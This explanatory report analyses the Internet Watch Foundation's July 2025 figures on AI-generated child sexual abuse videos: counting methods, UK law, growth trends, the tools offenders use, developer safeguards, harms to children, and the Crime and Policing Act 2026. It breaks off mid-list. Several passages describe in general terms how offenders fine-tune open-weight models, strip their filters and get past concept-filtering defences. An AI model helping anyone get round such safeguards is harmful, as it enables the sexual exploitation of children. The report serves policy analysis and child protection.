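# The rise in AI-generated child sexual abuse videos reported by the Internet Watch Foundation in July 2025

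## What did the Internet Watch Foundation report in July 2025?

On 11 July 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, announced that its analysts had confirmed 1,286 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse between January and June of that year, up from two in the same period of 2024. Analysts placed 1,006 of the 1,286 videos (78%) in Category A, the most severe of the UK's three grades. They had also found AI-generated abuse images or videos on 210 webpages, up from 42 a year earlier. The IWF published the figures in a press release, *Full feature-length AI films of child sexual abuse will be ‘inevitable’* (2025).

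Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images and videos that are criminal under UK law. The IWF counts both webpages and individual videos. A "report" in its statistics is a webpage that an analyst has assessed, and one page may hold a single file or many. STV News, in *AI-generated child sex abuse videos 'now as lifelike as real footage'* (2025), listed a 400% rise in confirmed reports and the rise from 42 to 210 webpages as though they were separate findings, but both describe the same increase. The video figure is a worldwide count, as The New York Times' *A.I.-Generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the internet* made clear, so it does not measure how much of this material people in Britain make or watch.

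### A hotline with permission to search

The internet industry set up the Internet Watch Foundation in 1996 as a hotline for the public and IT professionals to report criminal content. It is an independent non-profit funded by service providers, mobile networks, and makers of software and hardware. Its legal position is based on a *Memorandum of Understanding* between police chiefs and the Crown Prosecution Service, the prosecuting authority for England and Wales.

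It needs such an agreement because the offence is broad. The courts have held that downloading an indecent image of a child counts as "making" one, because it creates a new copy. An analyst who opened a suspect file to check it would therefore risk prosecution. Section 46 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 created a defence for people who can prove that they had to make the copy to prevent, detect or investigate crime. In the memorandum, prosecutors and police explain when they will accept that defence and recognise the IWF as a body that takes reports from others and may also "seek out illegal content online". Anyone who searches without a legitimate duty to do so is liable to prosecution, so in practice a newspaper could not lawfully repeat the IWF's search to check its count.

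The IWF dates its permission to search to 2014, after the hotline was set up, though its accounts differ on who gave it. The July 2025 release credits the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the prosecution service. The IWF's *IWF announce record reports of child sexual abuse online* instead credits the then prime minister, David Cameron, with approving searches from April 2014, and an older IWF release dates the Director's permission to around June 2013. Most likely, permission came in 2013 and the searches began the following spring. The Register (2015) reported that prosecutors and police revised the memorandum to cover this work after the murders of two children, Tia Sharp and April Jones.

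Searching greatly increased the number of reports the charity confirmed, from 13,182 in 2013, the last full year without it, to 68,092 in 2015, the first full year with it. By 2025, 64% of all the reports analysts assessed came from searching, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Where Our Reports Come From*. Any IWF total therefore depends partly on how many analysts there are and where they choose to look.

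### From webpage to takedown

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* lists only 17 analysts, who search and assess pages, and 14 assessors, who grade individual files, with a separate team of five checking the work. An analyst personally looks at each page and decides whether anything on it is criminal under UK law, wherever it came from. If it is, and the analyst acts to get it removed, the report becomes "actioned".

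For a still image, IWF staff record the severity and the apparent age and sex of each child. For a video, they record only the most severe grade that applies to any part of it, whether the video lasts a few seconds or more than an hour. The IWF does this to save time and protect its staff. One moment of Category A content therefore puts a whole video in Category A, which affects how the 78% figure should be read. The method also does not count how many different children the videos depict.

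Software then computes a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file. Exact copies have the same hash, so nobody has to watch them again, but changing a single pixel produces a different hash. Technology companies compare uploads with the IWF's list of hashes to block files the IWF has already identified.

Analysts decide separately whether a file came from an AI tool. The Internet Watch Foundation explained in *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, its account of the 2024 figures, that analysts labelled a file as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicated this. A convincing AI video without that evidence could be counted among videos not made with AI.

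To get a page removed, analysts first have to find the server. They use at least three tracing methods, and in 2025 more than 99% of what they found was on servers outside the UK. The Internet Watch Foundation's *How we assess & remove content* sets out what happens next:

- If the server is in the UK, the IWF checks with the police for any live investigation and sends the host a notice that it must obey. Removal often takes a matter of hours.
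- Most of the material is in countries that belong to INHOPE, an international network of hotlines. There the report goes to the local hotline, and in the United States the IWF can alert the hosting company at the same moment.
- Where no such hotline exists, the report travels through Britain's National Crime Agency and Interpol to the local police.

If a foreign page is still up after an agreed grace period, the IWF contacts the host itself.

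### How UK law classes the imagery

AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in the UK when the IWF published its figures. Making, possessing and sharing it were all offences, however the material was produced, according to IWF guidance for professionals in England. Which law applies depends on whether the image looks like a photograph.

Section 7 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 defines a pseudo-photograph as any image that appears to be a photograph, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". The wording on pseudo-photographs took effect in February 1995, long before generative AI, but it covers images made with any technology. Under the Act, it is an offence to make, distribute or show an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, or to possess one with a view to distributing it. Simple possession is an offence under the Criminal Justice Act 1988. The same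 rules apply to film, including video. The child does not have to be real, as it is enough that the image gives the impression of a person under 18.

Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, prosecutors ask whether an image would look like a photograph if printed. If so, they charge it as a photograph or pseudo-photograph. The guidance includes AI-generated images among those that can meet this test.

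An image that fails this test, such as a drawing, cartoon or obvious computer graphic, may still be a prohibited image. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, in force since April 2010, makes it an offence to possess one. The image must be pornographic, show one of the kinds of sexual content on a statutory list, and be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The section excludes photographs and pseudo-photographs, so neither can be a prohibited image. These rules apply in England and Wales. Section 62 also covers Northern Ireland, and the Home Office's *Criminal investigations* (2025) describes the Scottish and Northern Irish offences on indecent photographs as very similar.

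The IWF records severity using grades from sentencing guidelines. These grades replaced an older five-level scale on 1 April 2014, according to the IWF's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content*.

| Grade | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Category A | Penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, or sadism |
| Category B | Non-penetrative sexual activity |
| Category C | Other indecent images |

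In July 2025, the law did not yet cover some of the tools, notably AI models that offenders had adapted for this purpose. Parliament was considering new offences to cover these tools.

### What the IWF said about realism

The IWF said that every AI video it had confirmed so far in 2025 was so convincing that it had to be treated in law exactly like genuine footage. The Japan Times (2025) understated this by writing that it was true of "the majority". All 1,286 videos were legally pseudo-photographs, and none were prohibited images. That threshold concerns general appearance, so a video can meet it and still look synthetic to a trained analyst. Since the IWF had logged all of these videos as AI-generated, it must have had some evidence for each one, even if that was only where an analyst found it.

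The release is inconsistent about the stronger claim that AI videos are "indistinguishable" from real ones. In its opening paragraph, experts warn that AI video "is now" indistinguishable from genuine imagery. Further down, Derek Ray-Hill, the IWF's interim chief executive, says that such videos "can be" indistinguishable from genuine films. Ray-Hill's version is more reliable. It means that the best videos had reached that level, and the IWF gave no figure for how many had.

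The headline was about feature-length films. Ray-Hill said that at the current rate it was "inevitable we are moving towards a time" when criminals could make full-length synthetic abuse films of real children. The IWF did not report finding any such film. It based this forecast on how quickly quality had improved, and the forecast applied only if nobody took urgent action first.

### What analysts had seen before 2025

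Still images had gone through the same change earlier. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) reports that, by October 2023, most of the AI-generated abuse imagery its analysts identified was realistic enough to count as real under UK law. Video was well behind, and when analysts examined a forum that month on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software, they found no AI videos there.

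Analysts went back in March and April 2024 and found nine AI-generated videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* (2024) describes all nine as deepfakes, meaning real footage altered with AI to show another person's face. The underlying footage was either adult pornography or existing abuse material, and the results were convincing because it was real. Analysts found some deepfakes very hard to tell from genuine recordings, and sometimes could do so only because they already knew the victim's face.

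The first fully synthetic video, with no underlying real footage, reached analysts in early 2024, shortly after the first deepfakes. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, an analyst recalls it as closer to a choppy series of photographs than a proper video. By July 2024 the charity had seen a handful of wholly AI-made clips, each about 20 seconds long, The Guardian reported in *AI advances could lead to more child sexual abuse videos, watchdog warns* (2024). The IWF judged then that these could not yet pass for real. In July 2025 a senior analyst, whom the charity called Jeff, described the quality as "alarmingly high".

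The IWF counted two AI videos for January to June 2024, although it had found nine on a single forum that spring. The counts probably differ because the forum study was a separate exercise, which the IWF says it left out of its 2024 webpage figures. If the half-year comparison also leaves it out, "two" is the number of AI videos that analysts confirmed in their routine work, and the IWF knew of more.

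### First reactions

Jess Phillips, the minister for safeguarding and violence against women and girls, called the statistics "utterly horrific". She pointed to two new laws the government had introduced, one aimed at people who own tools for generating the material and the other at people with manuals on how to misuse legitimate AI tools. She said both groups would soon face longer prison sentences.

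The other people whose statements the IWF published wanted obligations on the companies that build AI. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, said young people were contacting its helpline, Childline, in distress after seeing AI-generated abuse content in their own likeness. Govender called for generative AI developers to have a statutory duty of care to children. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee, argued that without a regulatory framework for AI the UK risked losing its chance to shape the technology. Onwurah wanted safety by design, which means building in protections from the start. Ray-Hill welcomed the new offences but also asked for a UK regulatory framework for AI, and the IWF said the government must honour its manifesto commitment by introducing binding regulation.

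The IWF gathered these statements for its own release, so they show how the government and the charity's allies received the figures, which none of the speakers had tested. Frances Frost of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which works to stop people offending against children, added separate evidence that twice as many people as in the previous year had contacted its helpline with worries about their own use of AI images. Of those who said they viewed such images, 91% had also viewed sexual images of children made without AI. These people had sought help and may not resemble other viewers.

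On the same day, the charity also presented the figures to European Union governments. In *IWF urges for ‘loophole’ to be closed in proposed EU laws* (2025), it asked them to drop an exception in a draft directive that would have let people possess AI-generated abuse imagery for "personal use".

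## Do the figures show real growth?

The IWF's figures show real growth, but only roughly how much. AI-generated videos rose from almost none of the criminal videos its analysts assessed in 2024 to about 5% in 2025, and changes in how the analysts worked are unlikely to explain all of that rise. The ratio in the July 2025 announcement, 1,286 videos against two, is much weaker evidence because a few more finds in early 2024 would have greatly reduced it. If still images are included, the AI material the IWF confirmed grew by only 14% in 2025.

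### What the count measures

The apparent growth depends on what is counted. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 491 reports with realistic AI imagery in 2025, up 154% from 193 in 2024. Those reports contained 8,029 images and videos, up 14% from 2024, which is the rise the charity announced in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Videos alone rose about 265-fold, from 13 to 3,443. Reports grew faster than files because the average report contained about 16 files in 2025, down from about 36 in 2024.

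The Internet Watch Foundation tells videos apart by their hashes, so it could count a trimmed or compressed copy as a new video. The number of separately made videos may therefore be lower than 3,443. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, some creators also generate large sets of images of the same child. If they do the same with video, one prolific creator could noticeably raise the total.

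None of these numbers measures prevalence, meaning how much AI-generated abuse material exists or how many people see it. To estimate that, researchers would have to randomly sample a defined part of the internet or survey people. IWF analysts instead search where they expect to find criminal material. In the summary of its annual report, the IWF (2026) warns against reading its findings as "a measure of global prevalence". The IWF also says its AI video total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. If a tip leads analysts to a busy site that has been running for a year, the count jumps even if production hasn't risen.

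Analysts also cannot see everything. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), a report on AI-generated abuse imagery, states that the charity cannot see a "substantial proportion" of this material, partly because people keep it on offline devices or exchange it over encrypted networks. If they moved it to open websites, the count would rise even if production stayed the same.

### The half-year figures

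Subtracting the January–June figures from the annual totals shows when the growth happened.

| | Jan–Jun 2024 | Jul–Dec 2024 (by subtraction) | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 2 | 11 | 1,286 | 2,157 |
| Reports with AI imagery | 42 | 151 | 210 | 281 |

Most of the proportional growth in videos came between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, when the count rose from 11 to 1,286. Over the next six months it rose by about 68%. That is still fast enough to nearly triple the count in a year, but it is far smaller than the 643-fold rise announced in July, which was measured from a period well before the jump to the months just after it.

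Reports rose more gradually, by 39% from the second half of 2024 to the first half of 2025 and by 34% in the following half-year. The fivefold increase announced in July was so large largely because the count for early 2024 was low, with only 42 of that year's 193 reports coming in the first half. From the second half of 2024 to the second half of 2025, reports rose by 86%.

These subtractions are approximate because the IWF revises its figures. *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), published in January 2026, gave a 2025 total of 3,440 AI videos, which the IWF later changed to 3,443. The same release gives the number in Category A as both 2,233 and 2,230. The IWF may have revised the half-year figures too. It is also unclear whether the half-year report counts include prohibited images, which the annual figures of 193 and 491 leave out.

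The small numbers for 2024 matter more than the revisions. Adding the nine AI videos from that spring's forum study to the count of two would cut the 643-fold rise to about 117-fold. The increases by severity also start from small numbers. The Internet Watch Foundation reports rises of over 550-fold in Category A, over 120-fold in Category B and over 180-fold in Category C. These ratios imply that four of the 13 videos from 2024 were in Category A, eight in B and one in C, so the 180-fold rise compares 183 videos with one.

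### Did the videos become more severe?

The share of AI videos in Category A, the most severe grade, fell after analysts warned in the Internet Watch Foundation's July release that the material was becoming more "extreme". It was 78% in the first half of 2025 and 65% over the whole year, which implies about 57% in the second half. The number of Category A videos still rose, from 1,006 in the first half to about 1,227 in the second, but the number in the two lower grades more than tripled, from 280 to about 930.

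Even at 65%, the share of AI videos in Category A was higher than the 43% for other criminal videos the IWF assessed in 2025. The IWF takes this as evidence that people use AI to create more violent content. That may well be right, but the two groups also differ in other ways. The non-AI group includes footage that children recorded alone after someone had groomed or coerced them. The IWF also grades a whole video by its most severe moment, so differences in length could affect the comparison.

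### Fewer still images, more videos

The combined total grew slowly because still images fell while videos rose. The IWF gives a two-year total of 15,036 realistic AI images and videos. Subtracting the 8,029 from 2025 leaves 7,007 for 2024, made up of 13 videos and 6,994 images. In 2025, images fell by about a third to 4,586, and videos rose from 0.2% of the AI files to 43%.

The 2024 figure is slightly uncertain. The Internet Watch Foundation counted 7,063 realistic files in its account of that year, but the later two-year total implies 7,007. The published 14% growth matches the 7,063 figure, and using 7,007 would give 15%.

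The IWF's analysts think that producers may have switched from still images to video as open-weight video models became widely available in 2025. The charity says it does not record such switches and is reporting its analysts' observations. A change in where analysts searched could produce the same pattern, and the published totals are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Could analysts simply have watched more video?

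The figures show real growth to some extent. The IWF's *Analysis of Video Severity* reports that criminal videos of all kinds rose 50% in 2025, to 63,682, and attributes some of the increase to analysts reviewing more video than in earlier years.

That extra work cannot easily explain the AI figures. A 50% increase implies that the IWF assessed roughly 42,500 criminal videos in 2024, of which 13, or about one in 3,300, were AI-generated. In 2025 the proportion was about one in 18. AI videos therefore rose around 175-fold as a share of all criminal videos assessed, which already accounts for the larger workload.

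This calculation would be misleading if the extra viewing had gone mainly to places full of AI material that analysts had ignored before. But their forum studies show that they were already looking for AI videos by early 2024, and the fully synthetic clips they had seen by that summer were too crude to pass as real. If thousands of realistic AI videos had already been circulating, the analysts would probably not have missed nearly all of them.

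AI-generated material is still a small part of the IWF's work. The 3,443 AI videos made up 5.4% of the criminal videos it assessed in 2025, and AI images made up 1% of the 449,298 criminal images. About one in 635 confirmed reports contained realistic AI imagery. These shares describe the IWF's workload, not the internet as a whole, because analysts choose where to search and the charity also grades files from a UK police database.

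### What "indistinguishable" means

The IWF says the law treats AI images like photographs when people "cannot" distinguish them from real ones. That overstates the legal test, which concerns only an image's general appearance. An analyst could therefore decide that a video meets the test even if viewers could tell it from real footage.

To test how well people can distinguish real videos from synthetic ones, researchers would have to show them an unlabelled mixture and record how often they identified each kind correctly. Very few organisations could lawfully do this with actual abuse material. A study using lawful videos would be easier to run, but its results might not apply to abuse material. Hash matching cannot show whether a new file is synthetic.

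The IWF's legal classifications suggest that realism improved. In 2024, 581 of the 7,644 criminal AI files it recorded were prohibited images, meaning they did not look like photographs. In 2025, 82 of 8,111 were, and only one of the 82 was a video. The share of prohibited images therefore fell from 7.6% to 1%. Some of the drop could come from analysts searching in different places, but it fits what they say about better tools.

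A video can pass the legal test without being flawless. In *Harm without limits*, the IWF says that analysts no longer notice irregularities apart from minor blurring, which untrained viewers would struggle to see, but also that videos showing several people still contain visible errors, especially in the background. Since only one AI video in 2025 failed the test, some videos with visible errors probably passed it. It is therefore too strong to call all 3,443 videos "indistinguishable".

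More realistic AI videos are also harder to count. The IWF acknowledges that its totals may be too low because, as the technology improves, analysts are more likely to record AI videos as real when nothing in the source or metadata shows otherwise. Kerry Smith, its chief executive since August 2025, adds that experts can often recognise some AI imagery only because they know the victim and know that the events shown never happened. Analysts would not have that knowledge when viewing an unlabelled video of a child they had never seen. If they miss a growing share of AI videos, the published figures understate the growth.

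### Evidence from outside the IWF's searches

The best independent support comes from Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's helpline. Its head, Vicky Young, repeated in the IWF's January 2026 release that the number of people who told the helpline they used AI abuse images had doubled in a year. That figure does not depend on where IWF analysts search, though publicity about AI may have prompted some of the calls. A doubling is much closer to the 154% rise in reports than to the 265-fold rise in videos.

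Reports from children also suggest real growth. Report Remove lets under-18s in the UK ask for help blocking sexual images of themselves. By early October 2026 it had received more reports from children about faked or manipulated images than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The IWF assesses these reports, so they are not wholly independent of the charity, but children decide whether to make them.

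A survey comes closer to measuring prevalence. UNICEF, the police organisation INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, studied 11 countries. According to the IWF, they found that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The number is far larger than any in the IWF's statistics, but it covers only one year, so it cannot show a trend. It also counts children who say this happened to them, whereas the IWF counts files that analysts have found and judged criminal.

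Police figures are harder to use. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) quotes Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency as saying that British police were arresting nearly 1,000 offenders a month and safeguarding over 1,200 children. Those numbers cover all online child sexual abuse, with no separate figure for AI. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, supported an operation in 19 countries against a group that distributed wholly AI-generated abuse material. The operation led to 25 arrests and identified 273 suspects. It confirms that people were sharing the material in an organised way, but one operation can't be used to measure the rate of growth.

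### The first half of 2026

The IWF's next half-year figures, which the press reported in October 2026, cover only still images, so they cannot show whether videos kept increasing after 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as criminal between January and June 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

Some of the coverage blurred this distinction. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* states that the volume of AI-generated "material" had already passed the 2025 total. The figures support this claim only for still images, since the 2025 total including videos was 8,029.

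The 40% increase also depends on which 2025 total is used. Pandey gives 4,512 images, but the IWF's annual data list 4,586, which makes the increase 38%. Pandey does not explain the difference, which may come from a later revision.

The number of confirmed still images fell in 2025 but rose again in 2026, when analysts confirmed nearly as many in the first six months as in all of 2024. If producers did move from stills to video in 2025, they had not stopped making stills permanently.

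## What kinds of AI tool were used, and who is harmed?

When the Internet Watch Foundation announced the 1,286 AI videos in July 2025, it did not name any products or say how many videos each type of tool had produced. Other statements by the IWF and the Home Office describe AI models that offenders have adapted, ready-made services that sexualise ordinary photographs, and AI companion sites. The children harmed include earlier victims of abuse, whose likenesses appear in new scenes, and children who had not been abused before but whose photographs offenders could obtain.

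### The kinds of tool

Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, which the IWF usually calls "open-source". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen material to change its output. The Home Office says in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that offenders fine-tune off-the-shelf models on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, and that some sell the results at a large profit. It adds that the IWF found one webpage linking to models that offenders had adapted to depict 128 victims. People who buy an adapted model don't need the skill to make one.

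The IWF reports that offenders immediately started using the open-weight video models released in 2025, and thinks this "may also have contributed" to the rise in videos. This account, like the apparent switch from stills to video, rests on its analysts' observations. The timing fits, but hosted video tools also improved that year, so the timing doesn't show how much open release contributed. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of open-weight models dominated the making of sexual AI videos. The paper used sexual content in general as a stand-in for abusive content, so its finding supports the analysts only indirectly.

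Other tools need no technical skill. Nudification apps and sites make fake nude or sexual imagery from ordinary photographs, and in 2025 the IWF saw some of them start producing sexual videos as well as still images. It also found that some AI companion sites, where users talk to simulated characters, offered explicit conversations with child characters and generated criminal images alongside the chat. Members of the public had reached some of these sites through adverts on mainstream social media.

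The Internet Watch Foundation says that single applications now do what once took several tools, which removes the need for expertise. But its analysts also say that many of the files they see took powerful hardware and months of learning to make. Probably a skilled minority makes the most elaborate material, while easier tools bring in more people.

### Why control differs

A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request. It can refuse some of them, check the output before the user receives it, close accounts, and fix a safeguard once someone finds a way around it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that some companies direct users to sources of help when they try to make illegal content.

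Once someone has downloaded a model's parameters, the developer cannot see what the model produces or withdraw the copy, and the user can remove any filter that came with it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) points out that no central authority can then restrict the model's use. A licence may forbid abuse, but the developer can do little to enforce it against someone working offline.

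Hosting an AI tool on a company's servers helps prevent abuse only if the company uses its control over the tool. Many nudification services are hosted, but their operators built them to make sexual imagery and have little reason to block it. Mainstream companies can also fail to prevent abuse. Kamachee and colleagues describe a hosted image-editing feature that people used in late December 2025 to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent, at a peak of up to 7,751 images an hour. That figure is not limited to images of children.

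The sites that distribute open-weight models also have some control, because they can take down adapted versions. In May 2025 one large site banned models made to imitate real people. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users then moved more than 5,000 of these models to another site, which left some up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

### What developers can do before release

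Developers can keep known abuse imagery out of the training data. The Internet Watch Foundation offers them a list of over three million hashes to compare their files against. But Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that not all companies filter their data this way, and that developers trained some earlier image models on data containing at least some illegal material. Those models are still available.

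Removing abuse imagery from training data isn't enough by itself, because a model may still combine what it has learned from other material to produce it. Some developers therefore remove adult sexual content as well. Kamachee and colleagues compared two versions of an image model, the later of which was trained on data filtered this way. On a large distribution site, users had made about half as many sexual variants as non-sexual ones of the earlier version, but only a fifth as many of the later one. The earlier version had about 200 times as many sexual variants in total, partly because it was more popular overall.

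There is also evidence against relying on filters. One video developer reported filtering all of its training data, but its model still became popular for sexual content. The developer did not explain its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was weak or users undid its effect. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) studied removing children's images instead, and concluded that current methods give limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight models. It examined whether a determined person could get past the filter, whereas the comparison of the two versions shows what users did in practice. A filter that a determined person can get past can still deter many others.

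Testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material before release is harder than testing for most other dangers. Kale and colleagues explain that in the United States it is illegal to generate this material on purpose, even as a test, so developers either test with lawful stand-ins or avoid the subject. Hotlines are allowed to hold abuse imagery but cannot test whether a model will produce it. Police can run such tests but may lack the money or expertise. In the UK, the technology testing defence in the 2026 Act is meant to ease this problem.

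Kamachee and colleagues also checked what the developers of ten popular open-weight video models had published about preventing sexual imagery made without consent, a category in which they include child abuse imagery.

| Measure | Models, out of ten, whose developers mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4 |
| Further training to suppress sexual content or resist tampering | 1 |
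| Evaluating the model for this risk | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Addressing such imagery in the licence | 5 |

Most of the mentions were shorter than a paragraph, and no developer described testing what its model could do after fine-tuning, the main way offenders adapt open-weight models. Some developers may have done more than they published. The researchers read only English-language reports. They wrote to all ten developers, and the only one that replied said it had done some filtering and testing but did not say how much.

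The IWF notes that UK law doesn't require companies to test models before release or to share the results, and it wants the government to make testing compulsory. In a poll of 2,204 UK adults that the IWF published in March 2026, 78% agreed that AI companies should have to test for AI-related harms before releasing products. The National Crime Agency has asked the industry to invest in stopping the harm at source.

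### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argue that it lets many more people use a powerful technology. Universities and small companies can build on a model without depending on a large firm, and users can keep their data on their own machines. Outside researchers can study the model directly, including whether its safeguards still work after further training. Most uses have nothing to do with abuse, and restrictions have drawbacks too. Kamachee and colleagues, who want stronger safeguards, accept that staged release may burden academics and small developers more than large companies.

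The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that offenders can download them like anyone else, the developer can't take them back, and safeguards can be removed. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on open-weight models in general, put the number of models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that one company's safeguards still matter, although some people object that capable video models are already in circulation and other companies may publish theirs anyway. They compare the problem to online piracy. Determined users can still find pirated films, but one study they cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They think similar obstacles could considerably reduce casual misuse of video models, because many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are themselves minors, who may not go to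 much trouble. The piracy evidence is much less relevant to committed offenders of the kind IWF analysts observe on dark web forums.

The two sides also disagree about what standard a model should meet. The Internet Watch Foundation wants compulsory tests to ensure that AI systems "cannot be adapted to generate CSAM". Taken literally, that would probably rule out open release of any capable image or video model, since no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning by a determined user. A requirement to make abuse substantially harder would still allow open release. Developers could meet it partly by first offering a model as a hosted service, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the parameters only after fixing the problems they find.

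### Children shown in the imagery

AI-generated material can harm a real child even if nobody filmed any abuse to make it. The July 2025 release quoted a senior analyst who had seen sets of videos placing known victims in new scenarios. The IWF said in January 2026 that AI videos often included real and recognisable victims, but it gave no figure. People can keep making new imagery of these children after the physical abuse has ended and the old files have been taken down.

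Offenders also use pictures of children who have never been abused. In July 2026 the National Crime Agency and the IWF warned parents that criminals could steal everyday family photographs and turn them into sexual imagery without the child's knowledge. They advised families to review their privacy settings and limit who can see their photographs. According to the Home Office, some offenders use images of children they know.

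Some of those responsible are also children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children. Another survey, cited by Kale and colleagues, found that one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 reported being a victim of deepfake nudes.

Girls made up 97% of the children in the illegal AI images that the IWF assessed in 2025. This figure covers the files its analysts found, and the proportion may differ among children targeted in other ways.

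### Blackmail and reports from children

The Home Office says offenders use AI imagery to groom and blackmail children. Institutions can also be targets. The National Crime Agency describes a gang that took pupils' photographs from a UK school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images from them, and threatened to publish them unless the school paid. The IWF helped block the images from being uploaded.

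Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 13% of American victims of sexual extortion said the perpetrator had used AI to create the blackmail material. They also cite an Australian survey of young people in which 41% of victims said someone had digitally manipulated the material. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the Australian question also covers manipulation without AI.

The most direct UK evidence comes from Report Remove, a service that since 2025 has let children indicate whether they think an image is fake. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 reports of suspected faked imagery in the first half of 2026 and 397 in the whole of 2025, so the pace about doubled. If the IWF introduced the question partway through 2025, the 2025 total is too low and the comparison exaggerates the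 rise.

The label "faked" covers computer graphics and conventional photo editing as well as AI, so not all of these reports involve AI. It also records what the child believed. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the reports from 2026 and 221 of those from 2025 contained criminal imagery, but this establishes only that the imagery was illegal, not that it was faked.

The service received 1,894 reports in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026), so suspected fakes made up about a fifth of the total. More than a third of the reports with confirmed abuse imagery involved sexual extortion, with or without AI. By October 2026, the year's extortion reports had passed the 2025 total, and 95% involved boys, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. Blackmailers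 who contact children therefore seem to target mostly boys, even though nearly all the AI images analysts find show girls.

### Finding children in danger

Police use abuse imagery to identify children who need protection, and AI material makes this harder. Alex Murray of the National Crime Agency, quoted in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Professionals working with children given ‘vital guidance’*, expects it to increase the volume of imagery online and make victims more difficult to identify and safeguard. Investigators may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a real child as synthetic. Altered footage is especially difficult because it may show current abuse, a past victim who is now safe, or a child whose face someone has added. These expert judgements don't measure how many investigations AI has delayed.

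The Internet Watch Foundation also describes offenders claiming that genuine evidence of abuse was made with an AI tool. In the UK this is a poor defence to a charge of possessing the imagery, because realistic AI material is illegal too. The claim could matter more if the person is charged with abusing a child.

### People who view the material

Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the suggestion that AI imagery might reduce harm if viewers used it in place of photographs of real abuse. They argue that it may make abuse seem normal and draw in people who would otherwise have held back, though they present these harms as potential as well as known.

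The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's 91% figure is evidence against the idea that people view AI images instead of non-AI ones, at least among those who seek its help, since nearly all of those who had viewed AI images had also viewed non-AI ones. The figure doesn't show which kind they viewed first, so it can't show whether AI material led them to non-AI material.

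## How has UK law responded?

When the IWF announced its figures in July 2025, AI videos of child sexual abuse were illegal in the UK, but AI models adapted to make them were not. Parliament created an offence to address this gap in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but it had still not come into force in late August 2026. The Act also allows ministers to authorise the testing of AI models for abuse imagery, but does not require companies to do it.

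### From bill to Act

The government had put the new offences in the Crime and Policing Bill before the IWF published its July figures. Jess Phillips cited the offences in her response to the IWF.

The technology testing defence came later. The Bill already let ministers authorise tests to investigate models adapted for child abuse imagery, according to a government memorandum published by UK Parliament. On 12 November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson proposed new clauses, described in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), that also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The House of Lords debated them on 27 November, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026.

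### The offence of making or having a CSA image-generator

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. It makes it illegal to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping someone else to create them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a CSA image-generator, whoever made or adapted it.

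A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence can cover a model file, a small add-on that changes a model's output, or a website that runs an adapted model for customers. The images covered include prohibited images as well as photographs and pseudo-photographs, so a model adapted to produce only drawings would count. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland, except that the Scottish offence does not cover prohibited images.

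Prosecutors would have to show what somebody had made or adapted the model for, whether or not anyone had used it to make an image. Their evidence might include the training files, the seller's description or the defendant's messages.

The Act provides several defences, and the defendant has to prove them:

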